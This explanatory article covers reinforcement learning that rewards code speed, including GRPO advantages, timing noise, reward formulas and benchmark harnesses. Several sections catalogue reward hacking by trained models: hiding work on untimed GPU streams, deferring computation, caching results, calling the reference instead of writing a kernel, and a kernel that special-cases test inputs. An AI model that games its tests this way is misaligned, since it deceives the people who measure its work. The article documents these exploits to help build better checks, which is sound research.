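# Speed-only rewards in reinforcement learning for code generation: early exploitation and later loss of correctness

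## How a code model is trained to write faster programs

Reinforcement learning for code optimisation trains a language model to write programs that run faster. The model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the measured running time determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from similar programs. Training code models already commonly includes the same loop with a simpler score, whether the program passes its tests, but this does not reliably make their code fast. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model. On one benchmark of real software repositories, its changes were correct 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the speedup that human experts got.

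*AUTOVECCODER* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from its experiment, a function that averages the numbers in a matrix. The original C++ code adds the numbers one at a time, column by column, but the computer stores them row by row, so every step jumps across memory. The trained model, AutoVecCoder-8B, rewrote the loop to run straight through memory and add four numbers at once, using SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) instructions. During training, a test harness compiles each such rewrite, compares its answers with the original's and times it. The time becomes part of the reward.

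A model trained on speed alone may settle on a few fast but fragile tricks and begin to fail tests it used to pass. A speed-only run in the AutoVecCoder experiment improved for a few steps and then declined. Chambon and colleagues saw runs with no reward for correctness end at 0.0% correct. But Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, trained a model on running time and saw no collapse. The reward formula, the tasks and the starting model differed each time, so it is still unclear how much of the damage comes from rewarding speed and how much from these details.

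### From prompt to reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. It defines a probability distribution over the programs it may write for a given prompt. In the AutoVecCoder experiment, the prompt contains a C or C++ function, a request to translate it into a new function that uses SIMD instructions, and the new function's signature.

The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer is called a rollout. Rollouts differ because the policy picks each token (a word or part of one) partly at random. Jing and colleagues draw 8 rollouts per prompt, and Chambon and colleagues 16. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the update rule described below, used 64.

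Then the harness takes over. Li and colleagues compile each rollout and give it 20 seconds to reproduce the original function's outputs on a set of test inputs. Only the programs that succeed go on to timing, three runs each. The result is a speedup:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{running time of the baseline}}{\text{running time of the generated program}}$$

A speedup of 2 means half the running time, and anything below 1 means the rewrite made the program slower. Li and colleagues compile everything, including the baseline, at the compiler's -O3 optimisation level, so a speedup above 1 means the model improved on code the compiler had already heavily optimised.

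The reward reduces all this to one number. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to speed up assembly code, used one of the simplest possible rules: a program that fails to compile or fails any test gets 0, and every other program gets its speedup as the reward. The zero acts as a correctness gate, because a fast program that fails a test earns nothing. Other experiments use quite different formulas, but in all of them the policy gets a single number for the whole program, without information about which line made it fast or which line broke it.

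### From reward to update

The update rule in most of these experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the program more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose that the baseline runs in 10 milliseconds, that the policy writes five programs, and that the reward is the one in Wei and colleagues:

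| Program | Tests | Running time | Speedup | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | passes | 4 ms | 2.5 | 2.5 | +1.71 |
| B | passes | 8 ms | 1.25 | 1.25 | +0.37 |
| C | passes | 12.5 ms | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.12 |
| D | fails | 1 ms | 10 | 0 | −0.98 |
| E | does not compile | – | – | 0 | −0.98 |

The mean reward is 0.91 and the standard deviation is about 0.93. Program D is the fastest by far, but the gate sets its reward to zero. Program C is correct, but the update still makes it slightly less likely because its reward is below the group's average. If the other four programs had all failed, C would have had the highest advantage in the group.

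The update then adjusts the model's parameters to increase the following quantity, which Li and colleagues write in nearly this form:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}\,\hat{A}_i \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o_i$ is a rollout, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy after the change. The fraction measures how much more likely the rollout becomes after the change. The original version in *DeepSeekMath* also clips the fraction, so pushing it further outside a narrow band around 1 brings no more gain. This limits how far one batch of programs can move the policy.

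The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of code it wrote at the start, which helps if that code was mostly sound. But it doesn't check correctness, and one changed token can break a program while hardly changing the probabilities.

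Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that Wei and colleagues also used, relies on a second network's estimate of the reward instead of the group average. This network is typically about as large as the policy and learns to predict the reward during training. GRPO doesn't need it, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that engineers often run GRPO with far more rollouts per prompt, because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of the other rollouts for the same prompt.

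Because of this dependence, the policy learns nothing from a group whose programs all earn the same reward, however much computing time the group used. If all five programs in the table had failed, for example, every reward would be 0, and so would the mean and every advantage. The advantages would also be 0 if all the programs earned the same positive reward. Such zero-advantage groups are common when the reward requires speed as well as correctness. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, Chambon and colleagues found that they made up around 40–50% of groups at the beginning of training. Jing and colleagues note that running time cannot be used to rank rollouts when they all fail before the harness can time them, which happens most on the hardest tasks.

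Groups with nearly equal rewards cause the opposite problem. With two rollouts, speedups of 1.00 and 1.01 produce advantages of −1 and +1, the same as speedups of 1 and 10, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. Timing noise can therefore affect training as much as a real improvement. To avoid this, Chambon and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the spread.

### Counting correct and fast programs

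Two measures recur in the results of these experiments. The first, pass@1, is the share of tasks that a model solves with a single sampled program. The second, fast_1, is the share of all tasks on which the program is both correct and faster than the baseline. It comes from *KernelBench* (2025), a benchmark of 250 tasks in writing GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computing on graphics processors. The general form puts the bar at any speedup $p$:

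$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{\text{tasks with a correct program and a speedup above } p}{\text{all tasks}}$$

Setting $p$ to 1 gives fast_1, and setting it to 0 gives simply the share of correct programs.

If the five programs in the table were answers to five different tasks, pass@1 would be 60% (A, B and C) and fast_1 would be 40% (A and B). D counts toward neither. Testers often sample several programs per task to reduce the effect of luck. The standard estimate of pass@1, which *KernelZero* (2026) also uses, is then the fraction of each task's samples that are correct, averaged over tasks.

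Both fast_1 and the average speedup can be misleading without pass@1. Suppose further training breaks program C and changes nothing else. Pass@1 falls from 60% to 40%, but fast_1 stays at 40%, and the average speedup among correct programs rises from 1.52 to 1.88 because the average no longer includes C, which was slow.

### Reward hacking, and three faults that look alike

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor results on the true reward. For fast code, the true reward would favour programs that are correct on every input and quick in real use, while the stand-in is running time on a few inputs on one machine. The paper also showed that, across all possible policies, increasing the stand-in reward is guaranteed never to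 reduce the true reward only if one of the two is constant.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as a case where the proxy reward correlates with the true reward under the original policy, but optimisation breaks that correlation and leaves the policy with a lower true reward than it started with. A run that picks up some cheating but still ends with better programs than it began with does not meet this definition. Engineers tend to use the term more loosely, for any way of raising the measured reward that does not improve what they wanted to measure, so their usage covers several faults with different remedies.

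A timing exploit lowers the measured time without making the required computation any faster. In the early training runs of *CUDA-L1* (2025), a project to train a model on GPU kernels, 82 of 250 generated programs moved work onto extra streams, which are parallel queues on the GPU that the timer did not measure. The apparent overall speedup was 18-fold. The answers could still be correct, because the GPU finished the work after the timer had stopped. The fix was to make the timer wait for every stream to finish.

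Fast but wrong code, like program D, finishes early without manipulating the timing. It skips work that the answer depends on, so it fails its tests. It gets no reward if there is a correctness gate, but Chambon and colleagues warn that it can still get part of the reward if points for speed are simply added to points for correctness.

Code that is correct only on the tested inputs passes the correctness check. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs agree on all inputs, so, as Wei and colleagues explain, their harness uses a finite set of tests, about nine per program. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test inputs contain no negative numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognises the shape of the test input and returns the input unchanged, which passed with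 a speedup of 374. Loose tolerances also let incorrect code pass. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a KernelBench task whose largest correct output is about 0.000004, while the test accepts errors of up to 0.0001, so a kernel that outputs only zeros passes.

Ordinary mistakes can have the same effect. Li and colleagues print several programs to show their model beating the compiler, including a cipher that shifts each letter by four places. The rewrite matches the original on lower-case text, but not on spaces. The original turns a space into "X". The rewrite handles 32 characters at a time and turns a space into "$", except among the leftover characters at the end of the string, where it also gives "X". In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted nine typical mistakes of this sort in kernels.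 The usual check, which uses one fixed input shape, passed all nine, and a test with varied shapes and tighter tolerances caught all nine. Because Sarkar chose the bugs, the result does not measure how often models write them, but it shows that kernels with such bugs can pass a check on one input shape.

These faults occur together in practice. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another GPU benchmark, rejected 589 submissions by AI agents, 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit was computing at lower precision than the task required, followed by overwriting the timing function. Some hacks fit none of the descriptions above. In early experiments for *Kevin* (2025), also a kernel-writing model, small models copied the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel. The copy is correct on every input and is timed accurately. The GRPO formula makes this problem worse when the task is too hard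 for the model. If seven attempts to write a kernel fail and receive a reward of 0 while one copy receives 1, the copy gets an advantage of about 2.6, and training reinforces it strongly.

### Two uses of "cold start"

In most work on reinforcement learning for language models, "cold start" refers to the beginning of training, when a weak model earns almost no reward, and to how engineers deal with this. They begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. *KernelZero* calls the fine-tuned model its cold start initialization. When Li and colleagues skipped this step and applied reinforcement learning to the base model, Qwen3-8B, its pass@1 on tasks for AVX, one of Intel's SIMD instruction sets, rose only from 9.4% to 16.9%. Fine-tuning the same model on 7,685 examples raised its pass@1 to 62.8% before any reinforcement learning.

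Li and colleagues use "cold-start" differently. Their cold-start exploitation is a failure in the first steps of reinforcement learning, when training on speed rapidly amplifies a few risky patterns that happen to earn high rewards. A shortage of reward cannot explain this failure, because their speed-only run started from the fine-tuned model, which already solved more than 60% of the tasks.

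## Measuring speed so that it can be rewarded

If the test harness passes wrong programs, or gives the same program a different time on every run, reinforcement learning trains the policy on those errors. Chambon and colleagues, a team at Meta, found that adding running time to the reward barely made programs faster, so they first rebuilt the measurement, creating DMC-Optim, a set of programming-competition problems with new tests and a separate timing service. Their account covers most of the ways a speed measurement can go wrong by accident. Projects that train models to write GPU kernels have had to deal with policies that learn to fool the harness.

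### Tests that reject wrong code

DMC-Optim starts from DeepMind Code Contests (DMC), a collection of 12,275 competition problems with tests and human solutions labelled correct or incorrect. Chambon and colleagues used only the Python solutions and required at least one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. Comparing test results with these labels shows whether a new test is fair to correct solutions and whether the tests catch mistakes in incorrect ones.

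In a sample of 257 problems, the original tests accepted an average of 8.3% of the incorrect solutions, and on 81 of those problems they accepted more than 5%. During training, incorrect programs that passed these tests would earn rewards.

To fill the gaps, the team had a language model write small programs that generate test inputs, but not the expected answers. The team then ran human solutions on each batch of inputs and kept the batch only if at least two solutions gave identical outputs on every input. With the new tests, the average share of incorrect solutions that passed fell from 8.3% to 2.1%.

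The new tests also failed about 10% of the solutions labelled correct. On one problem, they exposed bugs in 7% of the supposedly correct solutions. On another, the inputs were so large that most correct solutions ran out of time. The team therefore removed any correctness test on which more than 20% of the correct solutions timed out. They dropped a problem if more than a quarter of its correct solutions still failed or more than 5% of its incorrect ones still passed. After these and a few other filters, 2,723 problems remained. The 5% limit means some wrong programs can still pass.

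### Inputs long enough to separate fast from slow

The original tests for the problems that the team later used for training took 88 milliseconds on average. Delays of 10 to 100 milliseconds, for example from the operating system's scheduling, can be as long as the tests. A simulation of such short tests compared two programs, one of which was 20% faster on average. With noise of around 100 milliseconds, checking which program met a time limit identified the faster one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

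Chambon and colleagues therefore generated a second set of tests, called optimisation tests, with inputs close to the largest size each problem allows. They allowed up to 90% of the correct solutions to time out on these tests, because a timeout on a large input is evidence that a program is slow. The table gives running times of correct human solutions on the 1,000 training problems.

| Tests | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Share above 1 s |
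|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.088 s | 0.145 s | 0.463 s | 0.42% |
| New correctness tests | 0.137 s | 0.407 s | 1.378 s | 1.54% |
| Optimisation tests | 0.334 s | 1.296 s | 3.710 s | 6.87% |

Most of the improvement is among the slowest tests. The median optimisation test still takes only 0.099 seconds, so noise remains a problem for many tests.

Some problems also have tests that all take about the same time, however large the input, so differences in speed between programs may be mostly noise. The team measured the spread of test times within each problem by dividing the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the times) by the median, and kept only problems with a value of at least 0.3. This left 1,302 of the 2,723 problems, which the team split into 1,000 for training and 302 for testing. In an earlier check on most of the same problems, each group of original tests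 met the condition on fewer than 4% of them. With the same reward based on speed rankings, a model trained on the rejected problems wrote little more than half as many correct, fast programs as one trained on the selected problems.

GPU benchmarks have the same weakness. Many KernelBench inputs were so small that starting the kernel took up much of the measured time, so the *Kevin* team enlarged them. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) kept only training tasks whose baseline took between 1 and 1,000 milliseconds, because noise and start-up costs dominate the timing of shorter tasks and longer ones take too long to evaluate.

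### Isolated execution

Running the generated programs on the same machines that generate the rollouts is convenient. Chambon and colleagues call this local execution, and it works well enough when the reward depends only on passing tests. To check whether it could also measure speed, they reran unchanged programs for 23 problems a total of 425 times. Each time, they ranked the program's speed against human solutions on a scale from 0 (fastest) to 100 (slowest). The gap between a program's best and worst rank averaged 41.2 percentile points, and the largest was 73.7, so the same program could rank among the fastest third on one run and the slowest third on another.

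The alternative was a remote service that runs each test on reserved processor cores, with 1 GB of memory and a 10-second limit. The standard deviation of a program's rank was 2.1 points on this service, compared with 11.0 locally. The team also tried four kinds of formula for converting local times into remote ones, using 36,660 pairs of measurements. All four predicted the remote times less accurately than guessing the average.

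Local execution also failed during training. Of the eight runs the team launched with it, only the one without optimisation tests finished. The other seven kept running out of memory, and none got past 1,620 of the planned 5,000 steps.

When the remote service returned no clear result even after retries, the harness ran the test locally, but only to check whether the program passed. If an optimisation test passed locally, the harness recorded a time of 10 seconds, the worst possible, so that a fast local time could never earn credit. Applying the same rule to correctness tests would have marked a correct program as wrong if the service failed on any one of its tests. If the service failed on one test in a thousand and a problem had 150 correctness tests, this would happen to about 14% of correct programs.

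Failures also come in bursts. In one run with a 32-billion-parameter model, the share of programs that the service handled without local help fell from about 98% to 54% within roughly 20 training steps, then recovered. During the burst, the average reward fell from its usual 0.34 to 0.02, which anyone looking only at the reward curve could have mistaken for a collapse of the policy. At the worst point, the service returned no errors, only results that the harness could not interpret, so an alarm that counted errors would not have gone off.

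### Repeated timing

Averaging reduces the noise that remains after isolation. DMC-Optim has around 120 optimisation tests per training problem, and the ranking uses the average over all of them. KernelBench tasks have fixed input sizes, so *CUDA-L1* repeats the same measurement many times. Each candidate kernel gets a GPU to itself, because sharing made the times vary much more even when the GPU looked nearly idle. The harness runs the reference and the candidate in pairs for 30 minutes, randomising the order within each pair because whichever runs second benefits from cached data. It then divides the measured speedups into seven groups and averages each group. If the averages differ too much, it discards the evaluation. Otherwise, it takes their median as the speedup.

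Some false speedups still got through. The harness therefore repeats the measurement on a second GPU whenever a speedup exceeds 3 or is more than twice the previous record, and accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. Measuring this carefully takes a lot of compute. Tehrani and colleagues time each kernel 100 times, and the AutoVecCoder harness times each program three times, which makes a lucky measurement more likely to earn a high reward.

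### Comparison with references

A running time means little without a reference, and the choice of reference can change the result considerably. Kernels from *CUDA-L1* were at least slightly faster than the ordinary PyTorch code on 226 of 250 tasks. They were faster on only 147 of 229 when compared with versions of that code that use CUDA Graphs, a feature that reduces the overhead of launching kernels.

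Competition problems have no single baseline program, but they do have many human solutions. The score that Chambon and colleagues use, $p_\tau$, counts a program only if it is correct and ranks within the fastest $\tau$ percent of those solutions. The harness first finds the program's rank on each optimisation test, then averages these ranks, and finally ranks the average against the averages of the human solutions. With $n$ sampled programs per problem, of which $m_\tau(x)$ meet both conditions on problem $x$, the score over a set of problems $X$ is

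$$\text{pass@1 at } p_\tau = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \frac{m_\tau(x)}{n}$$

At $p_{100}$ every correct program counts, so the score is ordinary pass@1. Smaller values of $\tau$ are stricter, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained only for correctness scored 43.5% at $p_{100}$ but 7.7% at $p_{30}$. Unlike the average speedup among correct programs, $p_\tau$ cannot rise just because slow correct programs start to fail.

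The human times come from storage, since running every human solution again for each rollout would be far too slow. But the service changes over time as its machines and workload change. When the team timed the stored solutions again, the new times followed a simple rule:

$$\text{new time} = 0.63 \times \text{stored time} + 0.053 \text{ s}$$

A test that used to take 1 second now took about 0.68 seconds, but one that used to take 0.1 seconds now took about 0.12, so no single multiplier can correct both. Without any correction, the stored times shifted programs' ranks by an average of 19.6 points. Correcting them raised the correlation between rankings based on stored and new times from 0.54 to 0.96.

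Small differences in the correction have a large effect on the strictest scores. The team scored one trained model's programs under ten plausible corrections, using the same measured times throughout, and its score at $p_{10}$ ranged from 41.1% to 5.8%. The ranking of the models they compared mostly held, so $p_\tau$ can show which of two models is better when both are scored in the same evaluation. Scores from separate evaluations are not comparable.

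Training was much less sensitive to the choice of correction. Eight models trained with different corrections in the reward ended up within 3 points of one another at $p_{10}$ when the team scored them all the same way, probably because an error that shifts a whole group's rewards largely cancels out in GRPO's advantages.

### Exploits of the clock and the tests

Noise affects good and bad programs alike, but an exploit can earn a high reward every time, so training makes it more common. This problem appeared before models were trained to write GPU kernels. In *Learning to Superoptimize Real-world Programs* (2021), Shypula, Yin and colleagues trained a model to rewrite assembly functions into more efficient ones. The model learned to exploit its verifiers, the tools that checked whether each rewrite did the same job as the original.

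The best-documented timing exploit is the use of extra GPU streams in *CUDA-L1*. KernelBench's timer puts its start and end markers in the GPU's main stream, so it can stop before work in another stream has finished. Instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent this, and the team had to change the timer.

Deferred computation also moves the work outside the timed period. In one example, a program that was supposed to multiply two matrices returned an object that only stored them. The multiplication ran when the correctness check read the values, after the clock had stopped, so the answer was correct and seemed to take almost no time. Before stopping the clock, the harness now checks that the output is an ordinary tensor (PyTorch's standard array of numbers) on the right device with memory allocated to it.

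Other programs in *CUDA-L1* saved each result under the memory address of its input. When a new input occupied the same address, the program returned the old result without computing anything. The new input has different values, so the old result should fail the correctness check, but in a few cases it fell within the permitted error. Still other programs reduced settings such as the batch size so that there was less to compute. The training prompt forbids both tricks, and the harness compares outputs on 1,000 random inputs, whereas earlier work used five.

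*Kevin* reports a flaw in the order of KernelBench's steps. The harness ran the reference program immediately before the generated kernel, and the kernel's output could be written to the same memory, which still held the right answer. A kernel that computed only part of the output could therefore pass. Running the generated kernel first solved the problem.

The most varied exploits leave the clock and the answers alone. The task is to write a new kernel, and these programs only pretend to. They pass the correctness test because PyTorch's existing code does the real work. *Kevin* describes three versions, and Tehrani and colleagues list six from their work on training GPT-5:

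| Exploit | What the program does | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Copied reference (*Kevin*) | Calls the PyTorch operation it should replace | Zero reward if the code uses PyTorch's neural-network modules |
| Fallback (*Kevin*) | Tries a broken kernel, then runs PyTorch when it fails | Zero reward if the code contains "try" or "except" |
| Inherited reference (*Kevin*) | Defines its final model as an empty copy of the reference | Zero reward if the code contains "pass" |
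| Baseline kernel (Tehrani and colleagues) | Calls the baseline operation and has no kernel of its own | Reachability analysis |
| Forgotten kernel (Tehrani and colleagues) | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Reachability analysis |
| Ghost optimisation (Tehrani and colleagues) | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Language-model judge |
| Identity kernel (Tehrani and colleagues) | Runs PyTorch, then copies the result with a custom kernel | Language-model judge |
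| No-op kernel (Tehrani and colleagues) | Uses custom kernels to add zero or multiply by one | Language-model judge |
| Unused output (Tehrani and colleagues) | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | Language-model judge |

The text checks in *Kevin* take little compute and are hard to get around, but they also give zero to a legitimate program that happens to contain a forbidden word. Reachability analysis is more precise. It begins at the program's entry point, follows every name the code mentions, and rejects the program if this never leads to a custom kernel. This catches a forgotten kernel but misses a ghost optimisation, in which the code mentions the kernel in a branch that never runs. For such cases, Tehrani and colleagues ask GPT-5 to read the code, with a list of known exploits and an extra category for new ones.

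A program can also do only a small part of the work itself. Some tasks combine a slow operation, such as a convolution, with several quick ones. Even the stronger model behind *Kevin* sometimes wrote a kernel for the quick operations and left the convolution to PyTorch. The team then gave zero reward to any program that used PyTorch's built-in functions.

It is hard to say which exploits matter most in training, because only *CUDA-L1* reports a count, and only for the extra-streams exploit. *Kevin* describes copying and its variants as frequent among small models but gives no figures, and Tehrani and colleagues give no figures for their six exploits.

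### Defences against exploits nobody has seen yet

Each of these checks followed the discovery of an exploit, so *CUDA-L1* adds three defences that do not depend on knowing the exploit in advance. When a program's reward jumps sharply, a second language model examines the code for cheating. The system gives this model the three most similar cases from a database of past hacks, which the team updates whenever a new one appears. This examination would probably miss a program that copies the reference, because its speedup is about 1 and its reward would not jump.

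The third defence, reward smoothing, limits how much any single program can influence training. The system subtracts the mean reward, divides by the standard deviation, and cuts off the result at 1.5 in either direction:

$$r_{\text{smooth}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},\,-1.5,\,1.5\right)$$

If the mean and standard deviation come from a single GRPO group, this limit would reduce the advantage of one copied program among seven failures from about 2.6 to 1.5. The copy would still have the highest reward in its group, so smoothing slows the spread of an exploit but does not stop it. It also reduces the advantage of a genuine breakthrough by the same amount. The paper justifies the limit by saying that a 1.5-fold speedup is already significant, but the limit is measured in standard deviations, not speedup.

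### Risky code under a correct clock

Even when every measurement is accurate, the reward can favour code that often fails. Suppose a policy can write cautious rewrites, which always pass the tests and have a speedup of 1.2, or aggressive ones, which have a speedup of 5 but pass only 30% of the time. If failures earn 0 and correct programs earn their speedup, the aggressive style earns 1.5 on average and the cautious one 1.2. Training therefore pushes the policy towards programs that fail 70% of the time.

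Chambon and colleagues also found a loss of correctness despite better measurement. They used the remote service and the optimisation tests to reward correct programs in proportion to their speed. Pass@1 ended at 43.1%, compared with 46.9% for a model trained on the same tests for correctness alone.

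## What "speed-only" can mean

Rewards called "speed-only", or something similar, differ greatly in how they treat wrong programs. The "Speedup-Only" reward in *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *SuperCoder*, gives a program nothing unless it passes every test. Chambon and colleagues' "optimization only" reward does not have that condition. Li and colleagues compare their combined reward with a "Naive SpeedUp Reward" (NSR), but do not state what the NSR gives a wrong program.

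| Reward | Formula | Wrong program | Correct, slow program | Correct, fast program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated (Chambon and colleagues) | +1 if fast enough, otherwise −1 | +1 if it finishes quickly | −1 | +1 |
| Gated (Wei and colleagues) | speedup if all tests pass, otherwise 0 | 0 | its speedup, such as 0.8 | its speedup, such as 2.5 |
| Floored (Li and colleagues) | max(1, speedup) | 0 or 1, not stated | 1 | its speedup, such as 2.5 |

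In the first row, "slow" means missing a speed target. In the other two, it means slower than the baseline.

### Speed without a correctness gate

Chambon and colleagues ran the ungated reward as a control, to test whether rewarding speed alone could sustain code generation. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with two definitions of "fast enough". Under the first, they kept only the optimisation tests that human solutions finish in under 2 seconds on average, allowed each program 0.5 seconds per test, and accepted it if at most 10% of the tests timed out. Under the second, a program's average rank against human solutions had to fall within the fastest 30%.

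Each definition had a binary form, shown in the table, and a bucketed form with intermediate rewards. In the bucketed form of the time-limit definition, a program with no timeouts earns +1, and the reward drops in steps of 0.2 as the share of timeouts grows, down to −1.

None of this depends on whether the program's answers are correct. The harness records a quick wrong answer as a failure, not a timeout, and only timeouts count against the program. A program that prints "0" and exits without reading its input would earn the full +1 under the time limit. It should also rank ahead of human solutions that solve the problem.

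All four runs ended at 0.0% pass@1 after 10,000 training steps, and so at 0.0% on every stricter speed threshold. Chambon and colleagues call this a complete policy collapse. They also trained the same model on the same tests with the same binary speed signals, but gave −1 to every wrong program. Those runs ended at 46.9% with the time limit and 46.2% with the ranking. A model trained on these tests for correctness alone also reached 46.9%. Two runs can differ by up to about 2 points by chance, so the gate prevented practically all of the loss in correctness.

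How the collapse happened is less clear, because the paper gives only the final scores of the ungated runs, without training curves or examples of what the models wrote. A model would score 0.0% whether it wrote fast but wrong code or text that was no longer a working program.

At the start of a run with a gated reward, at least half of the groups contained a correct program, so the model could already solve some of the problems. The ungated runs must have destroyed this ability, since a simple failure to learn is unlikely.

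Fast wrong code is the more likely explanation, because the formula rewards it directly. It would also be hard to undo. Once every rollout in a group exits immediately, all of them earn +1, every advantage is 0, and the update doesn't move the policy back. The version of GRPO that Chambon and colleagues used has no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. A record of the training reward would help settle the question. The reward should approach +1 if the model had learned to write fast wrong code, and would presumably be much lower if its programs no longer ran. The team did not repeat the experiment with their 32-billion-parameter models, so the collapse is known only for the small one.

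Speed credit can also leak to wrong programs in smaller amounts. The raw-duration reward, whose model ended at 43.1% pass@1, is an example. In the main text, Chambon and colleagues describe it as rewarding only correct programs, but the formula in their appendix is a sum:

$$R = c + \text{clip}\left(1 - \frac{\bar d}{10},\,0,\,1\right) - 1$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar d$ is the average running time in seconds. A correct program that averages 1 second earns 0.9, and one that averages 10 seconds earns 0. A wrong program that finishes almost instantly also earns nearly 0, while a slow wrong one earns close to −1.

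Correct programs usually still earn much higher rewards, because most of them run in well under a second. Rewarding wrong programs for speed matters more on problems that no rollout solves. A strict gate would give every rollout in such a group the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from it. This formula instead gives the quickest wrong program the highest reward, so training favours programs that fail quickly. The paper does not test whether this caused the drop in pass@1.

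### Speed behind a gate

The Speedup-Only reward in Wei and colleagues is the gated rule from the earlier GRPO example. "Only" means that it gives no partial credit. Their other reward, Correctness-Guided Speedup, gives −1 to a program that does not compile and a fraction of a point to one that passes some of its tests. Speedup-Only gives both failures the same reward, so a policy that never passes all the tests gets no guidance from it. It suits a model that already passes them all fairly often.

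Under Speedup-Only, any correct program, however slow, earns more than any wrong one, but the margin can be small. A correct program that takes ten times as long as the baseline earns 0.1, barely more than a program that crashes, while a correct program with a speedup of 5 earns 5. The reward also has no upper limit, so it can favour the risky code described earlier.

Wei and colleagues use a different definition of speedup when they evaluate the finished models. A program that fails a test, does not compile or runs slower than the baseline counts as having a speedup of 1. This makes sense for evaluation, because a user can throw away a bad rewrite and keep the compiler's version. But a model whose programs all fail, such as DeepSeek-R1, which wrote no valid assembly in their tests, then has an average speedup of 1.00, the same as the compiler.

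The same definition would be much riskier as a training reward. The user loses nothing by discarding a broken program, but the policy would learn that a broken program is as good as a correct one that is slightly slow. The AutoVecCoder reward may have this problem.

### Speed with a floor

Li and colleagues define their speed-only reward in one line:

$$\text{NSR} = \max\{1, \text{speedup}\}$$

They explain that the reward falls back to 1 when the new program is slower than the original, but they do not mention wrong programs. Their harness times only programs that pass the tests, so a wrong program has no speedup to put into the formula and cannot earn credit for being fast. This rules out the ungated reward that ended at 0.0%, leaving a reward of either 0 or 1 for a wrong program.

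Each reading has some support. The same harness also supplies the team's combined reward, which gives wrong programs 0, and the simplest design would do the same for NSR. But the formula for the combined reward contains an explicit factor that is 0 for wrong programs, which the NSR formula lacks. A failed program could also earn 1 by accident, if the harness records its speedup as 0 and the code then takes the maximum of 1 and that number. The published weights cannot show which reading is correct, because they belong to the model trained with the combined reward.

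The next table applies each possibility to the five programs from the earlier GRPO example. The first column of advantages uses the speedup without a gate, instead of Chambon and colleagues' +1 and −1, so that all the columns are on the same scale.

| Program | Ungated | Gated | Floored, wrong earns 0 | Floored, wrong earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, speedup 2.5 | −0.11 | +1.71 | +1.67 | +1.97 |
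| B: correct, speedup 1.25 | −0.46 | +0.37 | +0.32 | −0.17 |
| C: correct, speedup 0.8 | −0.58 | −0.12 | +0.05 | −0.60 |
| D: wrong, speedup 10 | +1.95 | −0.98 | −1.02 | −0.60 |
| E: does not compile | −0.80 | −0.98 | −1.02 | −0.60 |

If wrong programs earn 0, the floor protects correctness slightly better than the plain gated speedup. Program C, which is correct but slow, earns 1 instead of 0.8, and its advantage becomes positive. On a task where no rollout beats the compiler, the reward becomes a pass-or-fail score, and the policy still learns to write correct code.

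If wrong programs receive a reward of 1, program C has the same advantage as a program that does not compile. Even B, which is correct and faster than the baseline, becomes less likely, because the failures raise the group's average reward to 1.35. On a task where no rollout runs faster than the compiler's output, every program receives a reward of 1 and the policy learns nothing, whether the programs are correct or not.

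Before reinforcement learning, 35.6% of the fine-tuned model's programs for the AVX benchmark tasks were correct and faster than the baseline, 27.2% were correct but no faster, and 37.2% were wrong. If the training tasks were similar, a floor of 1 for wrong programs would have given nearly two-thirds of the early rollouts the same reward.

It would also have made risky code much more attractive. In the earlier example, cautious rewrites always pass and have a speedup of 1.2, while aggressive ones have a speedup of 5. If failures get a reward of 0, the aggressive rewrites have the higher average reward when they pass more than 24% of the time. If failures get a reward of 1, that threshold drops to 5%. If the cautious rewrites also only match the baseline's speed, any pass rate above zero is enough.

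The decline that Li and colleagues saw in their NSR run may therefore show that speed rewards are harmful even when failure is penalized, or only that they are harmful when failing code is penalized no more than slow code.

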